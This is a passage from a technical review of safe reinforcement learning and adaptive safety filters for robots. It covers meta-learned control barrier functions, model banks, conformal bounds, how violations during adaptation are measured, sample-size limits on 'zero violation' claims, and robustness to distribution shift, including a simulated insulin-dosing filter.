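$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)+\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(x).$$

The factor $\beta$, which was 2 in the drift example, sets how many standard deviations of caution the filter applies. Wang and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe with high probability if $\beta$ is at least

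$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det K_0/\det K_t}}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(K_t)}{\lambda_{\min}(K_0)}\,\chi^2_D(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $K_0$ and $K_t$ are the covariance matrices of the weights before and after the data from the new task (up to a common noise factor), $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, $D$ is the number of features, and $\chi^2_D(1-\delta)$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. The theorem states a safety probability of $1-\delta$, but its proof combines two events that can each fail with probability $\delta$, so it supports only $1-2\delta$.

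The theorem also needs assumptions about meta-training. For every task in the distribution, some choice of weights must reproduce the unknown term up to noise, and those weights must, with high probability, lie in the region that is likely under the prior. Wang and colleagues point out that a very wide prior can ensure the second condition but leads to more caution.

With ten features, $\delta=0.05$, no data yet and a prior that is equally uncertain about every weight, the theorem's $\beta$ is about 6.7. In the drift example, that would mean $u\le-0.57$ instead of $u\le-0.1$. Wang and colleagues consider the bound too conservative in practice and use $\beta=1.96$, the usual value for a 95 percent interval. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to their experiments, because such an interval covers a single prediction, whereas the theorem's bound on the weights covers the whole run.

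In the experiments, a simulated point moves across a plane to a target while avoiding circular obstacles. The disturbance has the same shape in every task, but its strength varies between 0.5 and 2.5. The training data came from safe trajectories that Wang and colleagues planned in advance, so meta-training required no collisions. They compared MAP-SAC with a filter given the true disturbance, a filter designed for the worst case, and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model) that learned only from the current task. MAP-SAC and the Gaussian process both received 20 measurements from a safe trajectory on the new task before starting.

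With one fixed obstacle and 20 training tasks, MAP-SAC took a path closer to the fully informed filter's than the worst-case filter or the Gaussian process did. When the models also learned from ten measurements a second during the run, the Gaussian process improved a lot and MAP-SAC was almost as good as the fully informed filter. The pattern was the same when the obstacle's position and size varied, even though the test obstacle had a radius of 1.2 and the training obstacles had radii of at most 1.0. With three obstacles and no learning during the run, MAP-SAC found a path to the target, but the worst-case filter and the Gaussian process did not.

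These results show that a prior from related tasks can make a filter less cautious. They are much weaker evidence about how likely violations are, because Wang and colleagues use only one test task per scenario and plot individual paths instead of counting violations over many runs.

Their method also assumes that the task doesn't change how strongly actions work, which excludes the delivery robot. Its speed is $u/\mu$, so friction multiplies the action instead of adding to it, and a bigger action has a more uncertain effect. Dhiman and colleagues learn $f$ and $g$ together, without meta-learning, and require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. The uncertainty in their constraint grows with the action, so the optimisation becomes a second-order cone program, which is harder than the original problem but still tractable.

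### Learning the barrier from a laser scanner

*Bayesian Meta-Learning on Control Barrier Functions with Data from On-Board Sensors* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the robot's dynamics are known but the obstacles' locations are not. The robot therefore has to learn $h$, which the paper defines as the distance to an obstacle's surface, negative inside the obstacle.

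A laser scanner measures points on an obstacle's surface. At each point, the method estimates which direction leads straight away from the obstacle, then creates artificial data points along that line, whose distances from the surface are known by construction. The experiments used five points outside the surface, spaced 0.1 metres apart, and one inside it. Meta-training draws random obstacles, gives the model a random number of points from each, and trains it to predict the distances at the remaining points. The model learns what obstacles usually look like, so on a new one it can fill in the parts that the scanner has not yet measured.

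The filter uses a lower bound on the distance as its barrier function:

$$h^{b}(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\,\sqrt{\psi(x)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\psi(x)}.$$

$\Lambda$ is the precision matrix of the weights, which grows as data come in. $\beta$ comes from a formula like Wang and colleagues' and depends on the scale of the measurement noise. Both teams take the underlying argument from *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true distance is at least $h^b$ everywhere. A robot that keeps $h^b$ at or above zero therefore avoids the obstacle with at least that probability.

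The guarantee also requires that the optimisation has a solution at every moment and that the scanner's range is long enough for the robot to ignore obstacles until it detects them. The proof relies on a theorem about a fixed barrier function, but $h^b$ changes with each scan, so an update could leave the robot outside the new safe region.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle with a scanner range of 3 metres, in six environments with one or more obstacles. The baseline was again a Gaussian process without meta-learning. Its bound was set at two standard deviations because its theoretical bounds are too cautious. The table gives the squared distance to the goal, summed over the run, with the barrier updated every second and every five seconds. Lower numbers mean faster progress.

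| Environment | Meta-learned, 1 s | Gaussian process, 1 s | Meta-learned, 5 s | Gaussian process, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 555 | 544 | 619 | 1,011 |
| 2 | 654 | 698 | 830 | 1,095 |
| 3 | 534 | 534 | 654 | 897 |
| 4 | 794 | 1,793 | 843 | 1,804 |
| 5 | 475 | 472 | 487 | 503 |
| 6 | 1,069 | 1,271 | 1,077 | 1,648 |

With updates every five seconds, the meta-learned barrier made more progress than the Gaussian process in all six environments, by 3 to 53 percent. The vehicle with the Gaussian process often had to wait in a small safe region until the next update. With updates every second, the two methods were about equal in three environments. Meta-learning therefore helped most when data were scarce. The Gaussian process also takes much longer to fit, which limits how often a real robot could update it. The table doesn't report how often either method collided.

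### Hardware tests without meta-training

Both 2023 papers test their methods only in simulation. Two preprints from October 2026 tested adaptive barrier filters on real robots, but neither uses meta-learning. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned prior with a bank of candidate models that covers ranges of wind, payload or tyre friction. At each step, the filter uses every candidate to predict the motion the robot has just measured, and adds up each candidate's errors over the last few steps. It then enforces the barrier condition for all candidates whose total error is within a tolerance $\eta$ of the lowest. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to a very large value extends the condition from the best-fitting model to the whole bank.

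Old measurements drop out of the window, so the filter can follow sudden changes. Suppose the drift near the wall jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 when the robot is at $x=0.8$, and the filter uses the last five measurements, taken at 50 per second. After 0.1 seconds all the old data are gone, and the robot has moved only about 0.06 metres closer to the wall.

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the chosen action meets the true barrier condition if at least one retained candidate is at least as pessimistic as the truth. In the drift example, this means a candidate drift at least as large as the real one. The best-fitting candidate may be too optimistic. With candidates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and a true drift of 0.25, the best fit is 0.2, and a filter with tolerance $\eta=0$ lets the robot end up 0.05 metres beyond the wall. A larger tolerance would keep the candidate 0.4, but the robot cannot compute the tolerance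 it needs, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose it by experiment.

In simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown payload descended through five gates while the wind reversed direction three times. Each filter flew from the same 26 random starting points:

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank of 11,341 models ($\eta=0$) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
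| Adaptive estimate with a safety margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ adaptive estimate | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the quadrotor climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The comparison favours the bank in one respect, because the bank includes the payload's effect on the controls, while the three adaptive baselines estimate only an added force.

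In their hardware tests, AL-Sunni and colleagues set $\eta=0$ and compared the bank only with the same controller using a fixed model. A fan blew a small Crazyflie quadrotor towards an obstacle as it flew past. The quadrotor kept its distance in all eight flights with the bank, but came too close in six of eight with the fixed model. A model race car using the bank completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but crashed on both types with the fixed model.

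Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, train a small neural network during the flight to predict the disturbance. They argue that earlier methods with offline pre-training make large errors when conditions change between training and use. Their filter uses conformal prediction to set its caution based on the size of recent prediction errors. At a confidence level of 90 percent, it finds the error size that 90 percent of recent errors did not exceed, giving newer errors more weight, and plans for any disturbance within that distance of the prediction.

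The simulations used a confidence level of 60 percent because a higher one made the robot too cautious at the start. The interval contained the true disturbance 57 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the setting, but the robot had no collisions in any setting. Briefly violating the barrier condition does not always cause a collision, so a filter can be safer in practice than its guarantee implies.

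These figures come from a version that estimates the disturbance from differences between successive states. Pan and colleagues also derive a stricter bound that avoids this approximation. In a test with one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, the robot stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the obstacle's surface with the looser version, 2.62 metres with the stricter one, and 1.59 metres with their worst-case baseline. The strict bound was therefore more cautious in this test than the filter it was meant to improve on.

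Pan and colleagues tested the looser version on a 38-gram quadrotor flying in a 7.6 m/s wind, at a 90 percent confidence level. The worst-case filter was again overly cautious, and an adaptive filter with a hand-chosen form for the disturbance violated the safe distance when the dynamics changed sharply.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests a safety filter that learns from a robot's observations and checks the current state 200 times a second. In one hardware run, the barrier value briefly became negative, and only an extra physical margin around the robot prevented a collision while the filter recovered.

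### What the filter needs beforehand

Even with an accurate meta-learned model, a robot needs enough control authority to stay safe. If the robot at the wall can move at no more than 0.4 m/s against a drift of 0.5 m/s, the drift pushes it through the wall. In AL-Sunni and colleagues' simulations, the three adaptive baselines collided only after the filter found no permitted action near an obstacle and fell back on the original command.

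A sudden change can also make a safe state unsafe. If the car that brakes at 2 m/s² is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.3 metres from the wall, it can stop in time. If it then hits ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 metres, and no filter can prevent the crash. AL-Sunni and colleagues' theorem assumes that such cases do not occur, so a designer has to allow for the worst change in advance, for example by keeping the car slower wherever ice is possible.

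The designer also has to supply the barrier function or, in Hashimoto and colleagues' method, sensor data for learning it. The prior has to cover the true dynamics, and a narrow prior can be worse than a vague one. Suppose the robot is at $x=0.8$ with a true drift of 0.5, but its prior has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The robot updates its estimate from 50 noisy velocity measurements a second, but the prior counts as much as 25 measurements, so it still crosses the wall after about 0.7 seconds. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior counts as one measurement, and the robot corrects its estimate in time.

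The uncertainty estimate of the regression model in both 2023 papers does not reveal this error. Its standard deviation depends on where the robot has taken measurements, not on whether they agree with the predictions, so it shrinks even as the predictions fail. Conformal bounds widen only after larger errors have occurred. A bank of models adapts quickly when the true dynamics are within its range, but none of its models fits dynamics outside that range. If the largest drift in the bank is 0.3 and the true drift is 0.5, even a filter that guards against every model in the bank lets the robot drift up to 0.2 metres past the wall.

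## How are violations during adaptation measured?

Researchers may count a robot's drift of 0.2 metres past a wall as one collision, as a dozen unsafe time steps, or not at all if they start counting only after adaptation. They can therefore report "few violations" for two methods that differ greatly in how safely they adapt.

### Several measures of the same run

Suppose an agent has a cost limit of 25 and adapts over ten episodes, with costs of 60, 45, 35, 28, 22, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 7. Another agent on the same task learns nothing and incurs a cost of 26 in every episode.

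| Measure | Improving agent | Constant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last episode | 7 | 26 |
| Mean cost per episode | 25 | 26 |
| Cumulative cost | 250 | 260 |
| Episodes above the limit | 4 | 10 |
| Cost above the limit, summed over episodes | 68 | 10 |
| Highest cost of any episode | 60 | 26 |

The improving agent meets the limit on average and ends well inside it, while the constant agent never meets it. But the improving agent exceeds the limit by a total of 68 over its first four episodes, and the constant agent by a total of only 10 over all ten. The mean doesn't show this because the improving agent's last six episodes are a total of 68 below the limit, which cancels the early excess. If the cost stands for wear on a joint, cumulative excess is the natural measure. If a single bad episode can injure someone, the highest cost in any episode matters more.

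A plot of the cost at each adaptation step would show the high cost at the start, but most papers average such plots over test tasks, which can hide violations. For example, three tasks with a cost limit of 25 might have costs of 40, 10 and 10 at the first step, 10, 40 and 10 at the second, and 10, 10 and 40 at the third. The average is 20 at every step, but the agent exceeds the limit once on each task, so the share of test tasks with a violation is 100 percent.

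Xu and Zhu avoid this by plotting the highest cost on any test task, which would be 40 at every step here. That measure depends on how many tasks the researchers try, so the same agent will usually look worse in a larger test. If an agent is unsafe on 5 percent of tasks, a test of ten tasks will miss all the unsafe ones 60 percent of the time, while a test of a hundred will almost always include at least one.

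*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini and colleagues) uses a different maximum. It takes the highest cost of any episode in each run and averages these over runs. Suppose the delivery robot speeds throughout only one randomly timed episode out of 50. Averaged over runs, the cost at each episode number is 0.4, well under the limit of 2, but the highest cost in every run is 20.

A high-cost episode doesn't prove that a policy is infeasible, because a CMDP limits the expected cost. If the robot chooses full thrust with probability 0.1 each second on the slipperiest floor, its expected cost is exactly 2. The actual cost still exceeds 2 in about 32 percent of episodes, and there is an 89 percent chance that at least one episode in 50 has a cost of 5 or more. To check the constraint, researchers can save each policy that the agent used and run it for another 100 episodes in the simulator,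 which estimates this robot's expected cost to within about 0.27. On a real robot, the extra episodes would add risk.

Li and colleagues count unsafe time steps, which suits their requirement that every state be safe. The count does not depend on severity, so a robot with a speed limit of 1.5 adds one unsafe step whether it runs at 1.51 or at 3. The count is also the same for 40 steps inside one hazard as for 40 separate entries of one step each.

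### Which episodes count

The measures differ most in when counting starts. MESA's counts exclude the unsafe steps in the data collected on the new task, and Khattar and colleagues' averages include only the policy that the inner learner returns.

ISDAC's plots are harder to interpret. Their horizontal axis is progress in meta-training, so each point summarises a whole test and doesn't show whether the unsafe steps came early, when the agent knew least about its task. According to the algorithm's description, the agent can also resample its task variable for evaluation once it has collected enough context. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the plotted episodes include those that supplied this context.

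Xu and Zhu's test plots start at step zero, before any update, so they include the meta-policy. Their meta-training plots show the cost only after one adaptation step.

Even a plot of every adaptation step may not give the cumulative cost, because one step can take many episodes. Each iteration of Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm is one episode, but a gradient-based method may run many episodes to estimate one update. If the plotted cost per episode stays at 10 for 15 steps, the total is 150 with one episode per step and 3,000 with twenty.

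### Safety Gymnasium and Half-Cheetah

Many of these experiments use Safety Gymnasium, a library that extends the older Safety Gym. Its simulated robots, such as a point robot and a car, move among goals, buttons and hazards, and the simulator returns a cost along with the reward. In Cho and Sun's versions, the robot has two controls and an observation of 28 to 60 numbers. The robot can drive through walls and hazards unharmed, which makes it easy to record long sequences of violations, but in a real building the first collision might end the episode.

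The library's own tasks are mainly for learning one problem at a time, so researchers who study adaptation build families of tasks from its parts. Cho and Sun vary the size of a circle and the number of objects. Moeini and colleagues remove the range sensors, so the robot can discover hazards only by entering them. Xu and Zhu, like Cho and Sun, have environments named Point-Circle and Point-Button, but the task distributions and limits may differ between the two papers.

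Half-Cheetah appears in even more versions. Li and colleagues added a speed limit to two standard meta-learning problems. The rewards in both problems subtract 0.05 times the squared size of the control signal to discourage effort. Moeini and colleagues vary the speed limit from task to task. Khattar and colleagues penalise the robot when its head is too far from a target height, and in MESA the tasks differ in which joint has lost power. A cost reported on Half-Cheetah is therefore hard to interpret without the cost function.

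### Six protocols side by side

The table compares how six papers tested adaptation. The row for Xu and Zhu follows their conference slides.

| Work | Environment | Test tasks | Seeds or runs | Experience of the new task | Cost during exploration | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | Three Safety Gymnasium environments | Ranges given, number not given | 3 seeds | A few updates, number of episodes not given | Average cost curve | 5 in Car-Circle-Hazard, after 10 in training |
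| Daaboul and colleagues | Point robot among obstacles | 106 in the main environment | Not given in the main text | Repeated updates | Mean episode cost at each step | 5 or 10, and 0.75 in an easier environment |
| Xu and Zhu | Six locomotion and collision-avoidance environments | Not given | Not given | Up to 15 updates | Highest cost on any test task at each step | Drawn as a line in the plots |
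| Ni and Kamgarpour | 7 × 7 grid | 10 | 10 runs, one task each | One episode per iteration | Cost at every iteration, averaged over runs | 1.5, discounted |
| Moeini and colleagues | Grid, two navigation robots, two running robots | Averages over 100 budgets per environment | Not given in the main text | 50 episodes in the grid, 20 elsewhere | Cost of every episode, and the highest in a run | 1–10 in the grid, 10–50 in navigation, 0–5 in running |
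| Li and colleagues | Two Half-Cheetah families | 2 and 30 | 3 seeds | Not given | Unsafe time steps per episode, timing not shown | No unsafe steps, with high probability |

The papers' cost limits are on different scales. Ni and Kamgarpour set a limit of 1.5 and assign a cost of 10, before discounting, to each step in an unsafe cell. An agent that spends one step in such a cell at the start of an episode therefore meets the limit if it does so in at most 15 percent of episodes. Because their discount factor is 0.9, an agent that enters an unsafe cell once in every episode also meets the limit if it waits until step 19, when the entry costs about 1.35. Moeini and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step on an obstacle, at any time, so a budget of 1 allows one such step per episode.

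Cost budgets can differ between methods in the same comparison. Moeini and colleagues tested their own method on navigation with budgets from 10 to 50, but tested their Safe AD baseline with budgets from 0 to 50. The average budget was therefore 30 for their method and about 25 for Safe AD, so the two methods' average costs are comparable only relative to each agent's own budget.

The shaded bands around the curves also represent different quantities. Li and colleagues, like Daaboul and colleagues, show one standard deviation, which describes how much results vary. Cho and Sun, like Moeini and colleagues, show the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average. With three seeds, the standard error is 58 percent of the standard deviation, so Cho and Sun's bands would look narrower than Li and colleagues' even if both sets of results varied equally.

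### How much does a result of zero violations prove?

If a violation occurs with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this outcome at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent has no violations in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero violations in 30 runs are therefore compatible with a violation rate of about 10 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a violation, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

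Ni and Kamgarpour saw no violations in ten runs. The exact formula, which is more accurate than the approximation for so few runs, gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the violation rate at 95 percent confidence. Their theorem allows a total failure probability of only about 5 percent for the settings worked out earlier. Ruling out a higher rate at the same confidence would take 59 runs without a violation.

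These calculations require independent runs, which researchers can easily overcount. A seed fixes the random numbers for one training run, so three seeds usually mean three separately trained agents. Running each agent for thousands of episodes shows only how safe those three agents are. If some training runs produce unsafe agents and others do not, the sample size is three, and three clean results are compatible with 63 percent of training runs producing unsafe agents. In Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, for example, the number of mistakes depended heavily on which pretrained safety policy the agent used.

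The same problem arises across tasks. Li and colleagues tested 30 target speeds with each of three seeds. If a failure depends on the target speed, testing another agent on the same 30 speeds adds little information about untested speeds. Their violations averaged near zero, but not exactly zero, and they plot only five of the 30 tasks individually. An average of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, for example, could mean 15 unsafe steps per episode on one task and none on the other 29.

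Small samples also make it difficult to rank methods. If two equally safe methods each get 30 runs and three of the 60 runs contain a violation, all three violations will fall on the same method about 24 percent of the time by chance. A result of zero violations against three is therefore weak evidence that one method is safer.

Higher violation rates are easier to measure. If an agent violates the limit in half its runs, 30 runs are enough to show that it is unsafe, but methods that seem safe need larger tests.

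### The missing baselines

Li and colleagues left the methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu out of their comparison because they could not get them to perform satisfactorily within their interaction budget. They suggest that poor sample efficiency may be the reason, which is plausible because gradient-based methods generally need fresh data for each update.

However, Li and colleagues do not give the size of the budget or show the unsuccessful runs, so readers cannot tell whether the methods needed twice as much data or a hundred times as much, or whether better settings would have helped. Data efficiency matters, but a method that needs far more practice in a simulator could still be safer when it adapts to a new task.

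Xu and Zhu's method had no violations in Ni and Kamgarpour's grid experiment. However, every algorithm there was given a safe starting policy, so the experiment tested only the adaptation step, not the meta-training that is supposed to find such a policy. In Moeini and colleagues' experiments with running robots, Xu and Zhu's method did not reduce violations, even though the team trained every method to convergence and tuned the baselines' settings.

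These results are compatible, because on the running robots the method had to find its own starting policy. The outcomes do not show whether meta-training or adaptation caused the violations there.

A more informative comparison would start Xu and Zhu's adaptation step and ISDAC from the same safe policy on the Half-Cheetah target-speed tasks. It would count unsafe steps from the first episode on, over several hundred independently drawn targets and more than three training runs. Repeating the test with each method's own meta-training would show whether violations come from an unsafe starting policy or from unsafe adaptation.

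## Do the constraints hold on tasks unlike those in training?

Testing an agent on several hundred target speeds would show how safe it is within the range it trained on, but robots also meet conditions outside their training. A new task may be an ordinary draw from the task distribution, or it may come from a region that training rarely sampled, such as the one oily floor in 500. It may also lie outside the training range, as a floor with $\mu=0.2$ does if the delivery robot trained on friction from 0.25 to 1.

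### Which guarantees cover which tasks

Most of the theorems cover typical tasks drawn from the task distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour guarantee safe exploration with high probability over the choice of task, and Li et al. and Wang et al. make similar assumptions about how tasks are drawn.

A guarantee of this kind can leave out rare tasks entirely. Suppose one floor in 500 is oily and Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm uses $\delta=0.001$. Its first batch of simulated floors contains about 95,000 oily ones. The algorithm may keep none of them, because it covers the most common tasks first and can leave up to 0.3 percent of the batch uncovered. The theorem would still be true, but a robot working in the oily building would have no guarantee on any day. Khattar and colleagues' averages can also hide a single unusual task.

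Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work, but their proof covers part of this case. It uses the task distribution only to show that the common safe policy is feasible. Each later mixture is kept feasible using costs the agent measures on the task itself. So if the common safe policy is feasible on a new task, all the later mixtures are too, with high probability, even if the task did not come from the training distribution. The agent may still perform badly, because its list may contain no policy that suits the task. It may even drop every candidate, and the algorithm does not specify what to do then.

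The same holds for Xu and Zhu's adaptation step. Its proof requires a feasible starting policy but does not require the new task to resemble the training tasks. On an unusual task, both methods therefore depend on whether the starting policy has enough margin.

### How much shift a margin covers

By Ni and Kamgarpour's bound, a shift of 0.01 between tasks can raise the expected cost by up to $0.01\,L$. For $\gamma=0.9$ this is 1.9, and the expected cost can never exceed 10. A policy with margin $\xi$ stays feasible on every task within a distance of $\xi/L$. For a margin of 1, this distance is about 0.005, so the new task may change the probability of an outcome by at most about half a percentage point. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L$ rises to 19,900 and the distance for the same margin falls to 0.00005.

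This worst case is often pessimistic. Suppose a robot has no cost in training, but on the new task it has a 1 percent chance at each step of sliding out of its lane. The distance between the two tasks is 0.01, so the bound allows an added cost of 1.9. The actual increase depends on where the robot ends up:

| What happens after a slide | Added expected cost |
|---|---|
| The robot is stuck, and every later step costs 1 | 0.83 |
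| The robot pays 1 and returns to its lane at once | 0.09 |
| The robot slides onto harmless ground | 0 |

The bound is more than twice the worst of these outcomes, mainly because Ni and Kamgarpour allow costs between −1 and 1. If costs cannot be negative, a slide can raise the cost by only half as much. The bound is also high because the distance is the largest difference between the tasks in any state, including states that the policy never visits.

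Another weakness of the distance is that it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Floors with friction 0.25 and 0.24 are at the largest possible distance, although the robot's positions on them differ by only 4 centimetres after one second at a thrust of 0.25.

### SPiDR: training with a penalty for uncertainty

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that trains only in simulation and then runs on a real robot without adapting. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one model's outcomes must be moved to match another's. For the two floors, this is the 4 centimetres.

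The usual preparation for this is domain randomization, the name for training on a range of simulated conditions. With a cost limit, the policy has to keep its average cost over these conditions within $d$. As and colleagues show how this can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, and both may lead to a state that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a model error of 0.05, the probabilities and costs are:

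| | Bold action | Careful action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the costly state, simulators | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the costly state, reality | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Expected cost, simulators | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Expected cost, reality | 5.40 | 4.95 |

If the limit is 4.95, domain randomization picks the bold action, which reaches the limit in simulation and exceeds it in reality. Adding more simulators of the same kind does not help, because they all underestimate the risk in the same way.

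SPiDR makes the policy leave a margin where the simulators are least reliable. It rests on the bound

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_i\big[J_{C,i}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_i\big[W_i(s,a)\big].$$

Here $W_i(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator $i$ and in reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in that simulator. $L_C$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change as the state changes. Computing $W_i$ requires the real system, so SPiDR uses the simulators' disagreement instead. It predicts the next state with $n$ simulators, sums the variances of the predictions over the state's components to get $v(s,a)$, and trains any constrained method on the cost $c+\lambda v$.

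Suppose three simulators of the delivery robot have friction 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a thrust of 0.25, they predict positions of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres after one second, so $v$ is about 0.1. At full thrust, the predictions are four times as far apart and $v$ is about 1.6. With $\lambda=1$, a 20-second episode at a thrust of 0.25 incurs a penalty of 1.9, almost the entire limit of 2, although the robot never speeds. A somewhat larger $\lambda$ would rule out this policy, even though it is safe on all three floors.

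As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a large enough penalty is safe on the real system. They also prove that the simulators' disagreement can serve as this penalty if the real system is close to the mixture of simulators and the simulators always disagree by some minimum amount. Without that minimum, simulators that are wrong in the same way would produce no penalty. The theorem also requires a finite $L_C$, which excludes costs that jump. The delivery robot's cost jumps at 1 m/s, and so does the cost in As and colleagues' own experiment with a four-legged robot, which becomes 1 as soon as any joint enters the outermost quarter of its range. The theorem therefore motivates those experiments more than it guarantees safety in them.

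The experiments are still among the strongest in this area because they include real hardware. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation with five seeds and ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and on the four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials per policy). On both robots, SPiDR's average cost stayed within the limit. Domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware. On the race car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the domain randomization policy often overshot the target. The Go1 completed every SPiDR trial without falling, whereas RAMU, a robust method that trains in a single simulated environment, followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials.

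In six simulated tasks that went outside the training range, SPiDR again met the limit, while domain randomization and training on a single model did not meet it in any of them. In five, As and colleagues varied a property, such as mass or motor strength, that had been fixed in training. In the sixth, a race car trained on a simple model drove in a simulator that included tyre forces and motor dynamics.

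Two simpler remedies did not make domain randomization safe. One was widening the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the other was training with a stricter cost limit. A limit of 7.5 in simulation lowered the cost on the real car, but not by enough. With a limit of zero, the training method did not find a feasible policy even in simulation.

The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, $\lambda$. To set it, As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first run is safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, but the designer then adapts the method by hand, using real data to make later runs less cautious.

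### Unseen patients

SPiDR keeps its policy fixed on the real system. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) does too, but adds a filter that adapts. The paper tests this on simulated diabetes patients, who differ in how strongly insulin lowers their blood glucose. The agent cannot observe this difference directly. It recommends insulin doses and meals, but the patient may not follow the recommendations.

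In one study, researchers trained eight common safe reinforcement learning algorithms for three patient groups (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups, for a total of 72 settings. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. This happened across algorithms, diabetes types and age groups, so the problem was not specific to one method.

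The filter predicts each patient's glucose with a model that has learned a set of typical glucose curves. For a new patient, it finds the weights $w$ for these curves that best fit the recorded data:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

$G$ contains the curves the model predicts for the patient's past situations, $y$ contains the glucose changes that followed, and the second term keeps the weights small when there is little data. Solving this takes one calculation and does not change the network's weights.

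The filter acts on three ranges of glucose, in milligrams per decilitre:

- Below 60, it forces a dose of carbohydrates and blocks insulin, without using the model.
- From 60 to just under 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small prediction errors there caused it to recommend carbohydrates again and again.
- From 80 upwards, it predicts the glucose curve for the policy's most likely doses, each combined with every meal size, and penalises those that lead to dangerously low or high values.

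The filter does not act between 60 and 80, although hypoglycaemia begins at 70. A patient at 65 is already below the safe range while the unfiltered policy alone selects the dose. The filter's penalties are also finite, so a dangerous dose remains possible. If the policy gives two doses a 50 percent chance each and the filter subtracts 5 from the score of one, that dose still has a 0.7 percent chance.

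For strong algorithms such as CPO, filtering increased the share of time that patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14 percent. It also reduced a clinical risk index and the variability of glucose. These results are good evidence that a fixed policy needs help on unfamiliar patients, but they do not show that the filtered policies met their limits. The new patients also come from the same simulator as the old ones, so they have different parameters but follow the same equations, which real patients may not.

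### Adaptive shielding

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use the same idea for simulated robots with unknown mass, friction or gravity, but they also pass the result to the policy. Their model, a function encoder, predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

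The functions $g_i$ stay fixed after training. The agent recalculates the weights $b_i$ by least squares as it moves, and the policy receives them as inputs.

This kind of model can sometimes go beyond its training range. The delivery robot's speed is $u/\mu$, so the model needs only one function, the thrust $u$, with weight $1/\mu$. Training on friction from 0.25 to 1 produces weights between 1 and 4. On a floor with $\mu=0.2$, a thrust of 0.1 moves the robot at 0.5 m/s, and least squares gives the correct weight of 5, though that value never occurred in training. The policy network has never received a weight of 5 and may respond to it badly, so a filter that relies on the model's prediction is useful here. Neither the model nor the filter would help on a floor where the wheels spin above a certain thrust, because no weight on $u$ describes that.

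The filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each leads, and removes those that come too close to danger. It sets its safety margin by conformal prediction. To limit the chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin to 1 percent, the method needs at least 99 past errors before it gives a finite margin. The agent can collect these errors on the new task, but it is unprotected until it has enough of them. It can also use errors from training, though these may be smaller than the errors on an unusual task.

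During training, a term in the objective steers the policy away from high costs. It gives each action a score between −1 and 0, equal to minus the share of the policy's expected cost that comes from actions close to it. This score can be too mild for dangerous actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose a policy chooses a mild action 99 percent of the time, with an expected cost of 1.8, and a dangerous one 1 percent of the time, with an expected cost of 20. The mild action scores −0.9 and the dangerous one −0.1, so the term on its own would make the dangerous action more likely. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues acknowledge that a larger weight on this term can favour actions with low probability. They prove that the term does not change which policy is best among those that never incur any cost, but the proof does not cover policies that do incur costs.

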